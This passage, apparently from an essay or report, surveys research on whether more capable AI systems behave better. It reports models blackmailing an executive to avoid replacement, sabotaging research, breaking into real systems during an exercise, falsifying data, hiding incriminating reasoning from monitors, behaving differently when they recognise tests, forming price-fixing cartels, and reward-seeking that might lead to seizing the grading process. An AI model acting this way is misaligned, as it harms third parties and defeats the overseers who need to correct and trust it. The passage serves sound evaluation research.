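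The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In an early version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finished tasks broke its promise 40 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. In the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

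The gap is more informative than the separate rates. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. Højmark and colleagues also tested choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and OpenAI's leaders. When the documents set users against the leaders instead, the model's preferences changed comparatively little during training.

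The late version of o3 had gone through more reward training and was presumably more capable too, so these results don't show which was responsible. In another of the comparisons, Højmark and colleagues tested the open model gpt-oss-120b alongside a version of it trained to cheat on tests. On average, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. Because both versions came from the same model, the kind of training probably explains the difference.

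Reward training doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reward training to develop the tendency. Still, it is evidence against assuming that the o3 result applies to all models.

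Like the agents in the view that peace depends on incentives, a model that seeks reward behaves well while its grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that its conduct becomes hard to predict when there is no grader, and that in an extreme case it might try to seize control of the reward process. If people stood in its way, it would have a reason to plan to harm them, even if it felt no hostility towards them.

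### Why varied training could go either way

Toy scaling laws in the blog post *Physics of RL* suggest that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied. A trick for solving one kind of problem helps only with similar problems, whereas working out what the grader checks may help with all of them. If developers spread a fixed amount of training evenly over 100 kinds of task instead of one, each specialised trick gets a hundredth of the practice, but the model can still practise reward-seeking on every task.

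The model behind this argument assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average from the start, and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. It also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not. The post calls some of its assumptions "strong and unrealistic" and recommends experiments to test them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to test such arguments by measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team tested this framework in several reward-training setups. Like the Price equation, it concerns the kind of training and doesn't imply that a more capable model must have worse aims.

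Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training made Claude's good behaviour generalise better, which seems to conflict with the blog post's argument about variety. They could both be right, because variety favours whatever works in many situations, and a sincere wish to help would also work in many situations if graders always rewarded real help. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers might prevent them with inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to disobey.

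Even a fairly accurate grader favours a model that aims at the score over an honest one. Suppose a grader judges 99 per cent of a million tasks correctly. A model that aims at the score and can predict the grader perfectly gets the same score as an honest model on 990,000 tasks and a higher score on the other 10,000.

A weak model may misjudge its grader and lose more than it gains by trying to please it. A stronger model will make fewer of these mistakes, so it can gain more from the grader's errors. Developers can reduce this advantage by grading more accurately, but as models improve, graders will also have to judge work that is harder to check.

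## Do more capable AI systems cooperate more in games?

More capable AI systems don't reliably cooperate more or less than weaker ones. Some studies found that models which reason at length before answering cheat more, while others found no difference or the reverse. In the largest comparison, which company trained a model was a better predictor of its behaviour than its size or reasoning ability. Games leave out much of what makes real conflicts dangerous, but they let researchers switch an AI player's reasoning on and off, which is impossible with people.

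### Apples and wolves

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind (2017) trained pairs of simple neural networks to play two video games by trial and error. In Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back. Each player can also fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a time after two hits. Removing a rival earns nothing directly, but it leaves all the apples to the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey, and both earn more if they are close together when one catches it.

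Larger networks, which can learn more complicated behaviour, made players more aggressive in Gathering, where they fired at their rivals more often, but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where they hunted alone less often.

The larger networks were better at whichever skill was harder to learn, which was shooting in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. In Gathering, a player can pick apples while ignoring its rival, but to hit the rival it has to aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, chasing the prey alone is simpler than hunting together, which requires each wolf to take account of the other. The payoffs don't explain the difference between the games. Leibo and colleagues matched players with aggressive habits against players with peaceful ones, recorded what each earned, and found that both games could have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo,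 Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for general readers, concludes that a greater capacity for complex strategies can produce either more cooperation or less, depending on the situation.

Patience didn't make the players more peaceful either. Those that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games, even though patience makes cooperation worthwhile for Ann in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, this was probably because shooting a rival helps only later, while the rival is away. But these networks treated the other player as part of the environment and did not reason about how it would respond, so the results may not apply to systems that do.

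### Models that reason before they play

Language models can reason about their opponents, and some early tests suggested that this makes them more selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the public goods game, four players each decide whether to keep their points or put them in a common pot, which the experimenters double and split equally among all four. If everyone starts with 100 points, each player ends with 200 if all contribute and 100 if nobody does. But a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of their own contribution back, so someone who keeps their points while the other three contribute ends with 250.

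Li and Shirado ran 100 single-round trials of each game with models from four companies. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the model cooperated:

| | Prisoner's dilemma, no reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, no reasoning | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1)** | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| **Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking)** | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
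| **DeepSeek (V3, R1)** | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| **Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on)** | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models cooperated much less than their non-reasoning models, but the two models in each pair also differ in their training, which could explain the difference. Anthropic's comparison used a single model with reasoning switched off and on, and its cooperation hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning.

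Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o work through the public goods game in steps. Cooperation fell from 96 per cent with no extra steps to 33 per cent with 15. This is better evidence that reasoning was the cause, because the model stayed the same. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step included the instruction to "ensure self-interest", which is close to telling it not to cooperate.

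In a single-round game, a player who wants only to maximise its own points should keep them. The reasoning models may therefore have been less generous because they were better at working out the best strategy, rather than because they gave less weight to the other players. They were also often less punitive. When a model could give up points to punish someone for cheating a third party, GPT-4o did so 98 per cent of the time, while o1, which was less generous than GPT-4o, did so 59 per cent of the time.

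Results were more consistent in the dictator game, in which the other player makes no choices. Models without reasoning gave away 41 to 50 per cent of their points on average, while models with reasoning gave away 28 to 42 per cent. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave less with its reasoning switched on, 32 per cent instead of 41.

Selfish groups earned less when the public goods game lasted ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. But in mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions.

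*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a 15-round game among seven copies of the same model. Each round, every copy received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish each other. Llama 3.3, which has no built-in reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

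But another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more when it reasoned for longer. It gave 9.3 tokens at its low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, so the trend within this one model is the opposite of GPT-4o's. At the high setting, o3-mini also handed out nearly as many punishments as rewards, and each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the victim. This probably explains why its copies ended up with about 37 tokens a round each, fewer than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed anything or punished anyone.

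### When helping is free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed a game in which players lose nothing by helping each other. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell whether a player that refused to help was being selfish or had correctly calculated that helping wasn't worthwhile. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each holds some of 100 pieces of information and needs four particular pieces to complete a task. The players can ask each other for pieces and send them free of charge, and the sender keeps its own copy. Yadav and colleagues told every player to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

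Yadav and colleagues compared eight AI models with a simple program that always asked for what it needed, sent what others asked for and submitted finished work. The program completed 204 tasks. The reasoning model o3 completed only 17 per cent as many, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent as many. The researchers measured capability by ratings from a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and the correlation between capability and performance was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.8, so the study shows that capable models can cooperate badly but provides very little evidence about the general trend.

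A team can fail because its members won't share, or because they forget to ask for information or hand in their work. To separate unwillingness from incompetence, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system made all the requests, and the models mainly had to decide whether to send what others asked for. In the other, the system granted every request, so the models only had to ask for the right pieces and submit the finished tasks. These are some of the results, as percentages of the simple program's score:

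| | Ordinary game | Requests automated (tests willingness) | Sending automated (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| **o3-mini** | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6 | 30 | 14 |

The o3 players could do the work, but they did not share information. One wrote that a piece of information would be a "great bargaining chip", although no player had a reason to bargain. About 39 per cent of o3's recorded thoughts mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. When Yadav and colleagues paid a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent, o3's output almost tripled.

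The contrast between o3 and o3-mini is less clear than the headline figures suggest. The weaker model, o3-mini, did three times as well in the ordinary game, but the two scored almost the same on the test of willingness. O3-mini's low score on that test is puzzling, because it answered about 95 per cent of the requests it received in the ordinary game. It may have coped badly with many automatic requests rather than refused to help.

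### Differences between developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games of pure coordination or strategic skill.

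Google's Flash models became more cooperative over three generations, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. Both companies' models became more capable, so greater capability can't explain both trends.

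Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and its small Haiku models about 40 per cent. Capability may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups faced different opponents. The larger models played only against simple programs with fixed strategies, such as one that always cooperates, and only once in each combination of game and opponent. The Haiku models also played against other language models, including some that nearly always cheated. The trends for Google's and OpenAI's models don't have this problem, because all six also played against other language models.

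Affonso's results also include two fairly clean tests of reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 played with and without extended thinking, and its two cooperation rates were 39.3 and 39.8 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without extended thinking and 26.5 per cent with it. If reasoning itself made models selfish, these gaps should have been much larger. The big drops that Li and Shirado found may have come from how particular models were trained, or from the use of single-round games.

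### What models do in the last round

An announced last round can show whether a player, human or AI, was cooperating only to avoid retaliation. Affonso usually told the models that the game would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth, so its earlier cooperation was strategic. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and still did so 57 per cent of the time in the tenth, compared with the 10 to 20 per cent that Affonso gives as typical of people.

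Opus cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but only about 5 per cent of the time after its opponent had defected. Much of the decline in its cooperation by the tenth round was therefore probably retaliation against programs that had defected.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) helps to distinguish retaliation from opportunism. Models played 20 rounds against a scripted partner that was either generous or extortionate. They knew whether the partner's reputation was good, bad or unknown, and after each round they saw a picture of its face, which might show joy, regret or anger. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each cooperated between 52 and 57 per cent of the time overall. But in the last round with a generous partner, when it could no longer retaliate, Claude always cooperated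 and GPT-5.2 always defected. Similar average cooperation rates can therefore hide opposite behaviour in the final round.

In de Melo and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round if a generous partner also had a good reputation, whereas Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round of Affonso's study. The studies may have used different versions of the model, and their instructions differed. De Melo and colleagues used a cover story and asked the models to explain every decision. Last-round behaviour may therefore depend on how researchers present the game as well as on the model.

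Cooperation did not generally decline between the older and newer generations of models tested. Claude's overall cooperation rate stayed at about 57 per cent from version 3.5 to 4.6, while GPT's rose from 43 per cent for GPT-4o to 54 per cent for GPT-5.2. The clearest change was in how well the models understood the games. In a game where cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, the older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while the newer ones always cooperated. Confusion may therefore explain some of the older models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma, both to cooperate and to defect.

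De Melo and colleagues point out that the newer models differed from the older ones in training data and safety training as well as reasoning. When the researchers reduced the newer models' reasoning, those models still did better than the older ones in the game where cooperating is always in a player's interest, so at least some of their better understanding seems to come from training.

Cooperating in the last round doesn't prove that a model is kind. It might have learned to do so from human writing, or it might not reason through what a last round implies. It also gives up only points, which it can't exchange for anything, while students in economics experiments usually play for money.

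### When successful strategies spread

If people copy whichever AI strategies earn the most, the strategies that win may matter more than the ones a model would choose itself. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a simulated population of 12 players, strategies that earned more spread until all the players had the same attitude. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperative players took over most often for ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral players narrowly led in the other two. With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced almost the same results as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in an earlier study.

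The worst result was for Gemini 2.5 Flash with one of its prompts, where aggressive players took over in 77 per cent of runs. They would have taken over in 67 per cent even if every attitude had done equally well, because they made up eight of the 12 players at the start. The simulation also randomly reversed a tenth of all moves.

The models wrote each kind of strategy on request, so the experiment tests how well they can play a role, not which role they would prefer. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own work, its aggressive strategies went from earning 61 per cent as much as its cooperative ones to earning 91 per cent as much. The gap in how often the two kinds cooperated also shrank, from 56 percentage points to 16, so Claude seems to have improved its aggressive strategies largely by making them less aggressive.

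In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to write selfish and public-spirited strategies for games including the public goods game. They then simulated users who copied the model and attitude of users who earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone earned little.

The two studies are compatible, because retaliation works differently in pairs and in larger groups. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish the partner who cheated. In Willis and colleagues' games, players see only how many others cooperated, so they can't punish only the cheats, and withdrawing their own contribution hurts everybody. Contributing also becomes less rewarding as a group grows. A player who puts in one point gets back half a point in a group of four, but only about 0.03 points in a group of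 64.

### Why the results conflict

Players have more reason to cooperate when they will meet the same partner again, because that partner can retaliate. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, found that people cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 29 per cent of the time with changing ones. The largest drop among the language models was from 93 to 88 per cent, for Google's Gemma, and one version of the Chinese model Qwen cooperated in every round with both kinds of partner. Since such models cooperate about as often when a partner can't retaliate, their high cooperation rates are not evidence that they foresee retaliation.

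Cooperation also depends on the opponent. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes experiments in which models were told how similar their opponents were to them. A player has a reason to cooperate with a near copy of itself, because the copy will probably make the same choice. In a public goods game, Gemini cooperated at high rates once the stated similarity reached 60 per cent, whereas Claude did not cooperate at all. Many of these studies measure how a model treats its own copies, so their results may be a poor guide to how it treats other systems.

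Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number can change how much AI models cooperate, even though the best choice stays the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 in 10,000 games between copies of five models. Cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When all the payoffs were 1 or less, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. The effect of the payoffs also depended on the language of the prompt, although the Chinese and Arabic versions contained a confusing instruction to maximise a reward in a game about penalties.

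How much past play a model sees can matter just as much. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports one game in which Llama 4 Scout, playing without explicit reasoning, cooperated every time when the prompt showed no earlier rounds, almost never when it showed one or two, 99 per cent of the time when it showed three, and never when it showed five. It is hard to see any strategy in this. A researcher who tested only one of these lengths could have concluded that the model almost always cooperates or that it almost never does.

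Games like the prisoner's dilemma are also widely discussed in the text models are trained on, so a model may repeat a familiar answer without working out which choice gives the best payoff. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested for this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both players get nothing after a rejection, but in this version the second player got 40 points for rejecting, and so would gain by refusing any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models set its threshold correctly, and it was the only one with special training in reasoning.

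Reasoning can therefore make a model more responsive to the actual incentives, which will reduce cooperation in some games and increase it in others. But Bin Tareaf also found that reversing the order of the two options reduced one model's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. An effect that large could hide a real difference between a weaker and a stronger model.

### A cleaner test

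GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4, the model families at the frontier since mid-2026, seem to have no published results in these games. Studies so far have mostly tested models that are now at least a generation old, and the trends across each company's models have been too erratic to extend to newer ones with any confidence.

A clean test of reasoning would use one model and change only how long it reasons. *CoopEval* (2026) describes such a comparison, in which Gemini 3 Flash plays with and without reasoning. Testing capability more broadly is harder because developers usually change the training data and safety training when they build a stronger model. The best comparison would be between saved versions from a single training run, or models of different sizes that had the same training.

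Everything else would have to stay fixed, including the opponents, the payoffs, the number of rounds and the information about earlier play. Researchers could repeat the comparison with several wordings, orders of options and payoff scales to avoid mistaking an effect of the prompt for a trait of the model. They could also invent games that don't appear in the training text, and check that the model understands them by including some in which cooperating always gives the player a higher payoff.

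The test should include partners who can't retaliate, because most of the games here give both sides equal power to hurt each other. If a stronger model treated powerless partners better than a weaker model did, including in the last round, that would be some evidence that its aims had improved, not just its foresight. The closest existing result comes from the dictator game, where reasoning made models less generous.

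## Do more capable AI systems do less harm in realistic tasks?

In their developers' tests, newer and more capable AI systems have mostly misbehaved less often than the ones they replaced. These tests are closer to real work than the prisoner's dilemma, because the AI can do things like send emails and run programs instead of choosing between two moves. Better safety training probably explains more of the improvement than greater intelligence does. A very capable system can still do a lot of damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

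### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. They played 21 games in seven scenarios, such as a race for resources or a crisis in which each side feared that the other would strike first. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then chose what they would actually do, without seeing the other's choice. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how far each model went, as a percentage of the 14 sides it played (12 against the other models and two against itself):

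| | Nuclear alerts or threats | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100 | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 93 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

A model that skipped a level still counts as having reached it, so the second column may include games in which a model threatened a strategic attack without using any nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Both times it reached that level, the simulation had replaced its choice with a more extreme one, as it sometimes did to represent accidents. Gemini chose all-out war once.

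Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. Payne scored the options on a scale where nuclear alerts counted as 125, tactical nuclear use as 450 and all-out war as 1,000. In games without a deadline, the median of the highest levels GPT-5.2 reached was 175, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, the median rose to 900 and it won six of eight games. Claude escalated about equally far in both conditions, but won all six games without a deadline and only two of six with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

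The models' written reasoning was mostly calm and calculating, so their aggression was proactive. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but 70 per cent of its medium-level actions were more aggressive than it had announced. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then, just before the deadline, chose a large nuclear attack that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

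### What the war game rewarded

The rules encouraged much of this. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A model playing to win therefore had good reason to escalate.

The roles also encouraged aggression. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk, and in some scenarios the attacker was told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne found that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, so the roles don't explain the differences between the models. But they may explain why all three were so aggressive.

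Payne's games had no human players. According to Payne, Max Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. But experts in a war game know that nobody will die, so their choices are an imperfect guide to what real leaders would do.

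Payne tested three models from different companies, without weaker versions of any of them, so the games can't show whether capability makes a model more warlike. They do show that a model can seem peaceful until its circumstances change. GPT-5.2 would have seemed the safest of the three if it had been tested only in games without deadlines.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, is the source of the blackmail scenarios that Kutasov and colleagues later used to test safety training. In the main scenario, a model manages a fictional company's email. It learns that an executive will replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The model also has instructions to serve American interests, a goal the company is abandoning.

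Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 trials, GPT-4.1 in 80, GPT-4o in 15 and Llama 4 Maverick in none. When the model faced replacement but had no conflicting goal, Opus 4 still blackmailed him 86 times, while GPT-4.1 never did. When there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflicting goal, no model blackmailed anyone.

The models' ranking depended on the scenario. Several of the lowest blackmail rates came from smaller or older models, which might suggest that capability makes blackmail more likely. In another scenario, the models could leak secret blueprints to a rival company that shared their goal. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B leaked the blueprints in 76 per cent of trials, though it blackmailed the executive in only 9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked them in 4 per cent and resorted to blackmail in 65 per cent. A low rate in one scenario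 therefore isn't good evidence that a model generally avoids harm, and a model may avoid blackmail just because it fails to identify the opportunity.

The scenarios can be criticised as contrived. Anthropic repeatedly rewrote them to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave, and closed off harmless alternatives, for instance by making the rest of the board unreachable. It found that models tended to choose ethical means when any were available, and at the time it knew of no real cases of models misbehaving this way. So the 96 per cent figure doesn't measure how often an AI would blackmail someone at work. But it shows that these models' restraint could fail when harming someone seemed to be the only way to achieve their goals. The four views of advanced AI differ on this kind of situation.

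Newer models do much better on the original test. Kutasov and colleagues report that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in it. But in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested recent models from six developers in new scenarios. Some models secretly sabotaged research they objected to or helped a user conceal fraud. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they warn against using the results to rank models.

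### Successive models in 2026

Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, reporting a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The system card, quoted in the online summary *Section 4a*, calls Mythos Preview the company's best-aligned model "by a significant margin", meaning roughly that it came closest to behaving as its developers intended. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but less well aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Taken alone, these results suggest that alignment improves with capability.

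The trend is not steady, though. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, scored slightly worse than Mythos Preview, about the same as Opus 4.8, and better than all other earlier Claude models, according to the copy of its system card in *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic then found that Mythos 5.1 misbehaved less than Mythos 5 but slightly more than Opus 5.

OpenAI reported a larger improvement in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would attack systems outside its assignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*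 reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

A test by the company Andon Labs suggests instead that more capable systems do more harm. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulated businesses, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The behaviour is still interesting because a cartel is a form of cooperation in which sellers keep an agreement with each other and their customers pay higher prices as a result.

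### Fewer lapses, more damage

A model that misbehaves less often can still do more harm. Suppose an older model does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and each lapse causes $1,000 in damage. The expected harm is $1 per task. A newer model does something harmful in only 1 of every 10,000 tasks, but each lapse causes $100,000 in damage. Its expected harm is $10 per task, ten times as much. If people also give the newer model five times as many tasks, its total harm is 50 times as great.

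By the same arithmetic, halving the number of lapses reduces expected harm only if the average lapse does less than twice as much damage as before. Anthropic seems to accept this reasoning. The card that called Mythos Preview the company's best-aligned model also said that it probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model the company had released. A separate Anthropic report in April rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

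AI systems have already done some damage outside simulations. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

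Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond completing the exercise. The episode looks more like harm without hostility than an attempt to gain power, but the lack of hostility did not protect the security company's database.

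Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. The model probably had no opportunity to attack anyone in most of them, so the rate per opportunity could be much higher than four in 481 million. In a simulated replica of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, a large improvement but still a high rate. Anthropic had not seen signs of misconduct this severe in its tests before release.

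### Models that recognise tests

Measured misconduct could also fall because models get better at recognising tests. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. It blackmailed the executive 55.1 per cent of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent of the time when it wrote that it was in a test. What a model writes may not reveal what it treats as true, but a difference this large suggests that tests can make a model look much safer than it is.

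A model that recognises a test may behave better because someone is judging it, or worse because nobody real can get hurt. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

The problem affects Astra's results too. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes Apollo Research's conclusion that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model so often recognised evaluations. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers tell it to. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra* calls it scary when a model attempts less misconduct but gets better at hiding it.

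Outside testers found less improvement than OpenAI's score of zero suggests. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra took malicious actions in up to 12 per cent of simulations in which it was unclear whether the model was allowed to use the internet. The post also says that Apollo caught Astra falsifying data in 0.17 per cent of runs of a research task, about half Sol's rate of 0.36 per cent. OpenAI's larger simulation showed a similar fall. I find a fall of about half more believable than a fall from 48 per cent to zero on a test OpenAI designed after a known failure.

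### Wrong goals or random mistakes?

The argument that a capable AI would seek power assumes that it would pursue its goals consistently. If its failures are random instead, they will look more like industrial accidents than the results of a plan. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether consistent or random failures become more common as models improve.

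Hägele and colleagues gave models the same task many times and divided the average error into bias and variance. Suppose the right answer is 0 and we score each answer by the square of its distance from 0. A model that always answers 3 has an error of 9, all of it bias, because it is wrong in the same way every time. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half also has an error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error is variance. A model that alternates between 1 and 5 has an average error of 13, of which 9 is bias and 4 is variance. They call variance's share of the error "incoherence", which in this last example is 4/13, or about 31 per cent.

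The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain it. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were slightly less coherent or about the same.

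Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is some evidence against a single-minded paperclip maximiser, but incoherence is only the share of error that comes from variance. If a larger model cuts bias from 10 to 1 and variance from 10 to 4, its incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, although it makes fewer errors of both kinds.

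The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training had aimed at those answers reasonably well. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. Christiano's concern about models learning to game their grading applies to that situation. Opus 4's misconduct was also highly consistent, since it chose blackmail in 96 of 100 trials.

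Random errors can also do harm. Averaging several answers to a science question removes much of the variance, but averaging can't help with an action that can't be undone, such as permanently deleting a company's records.

### Separating training from intelligence

Each new model differs from the last in safety training as well as ability, so a fall in misconduct between models doesn't show that intelligence caused it. Kutasov and colleagues found that training had large effects on copies of a single model. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training made it less prone to the biased reasoning seen in Mythos 5. The first Claude model with a perfect score on the blackmail test, Haiku 4.5, is from Anthropic's line of smaller models.

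To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary them independently. In this invented example, the figures are rates of misconduct:

| | No safety training | Safety training |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker model** | 20% | 4% |
| **Stronger model** | 40% | 8% |

Greater capability doubles misconduct in both columns. But if a company releases the weaker model without safety training and then the stronger model with that training, the public will see misconduct fall from 20 to 8 per cent and may conclude that greater intelligence made the model behave better.

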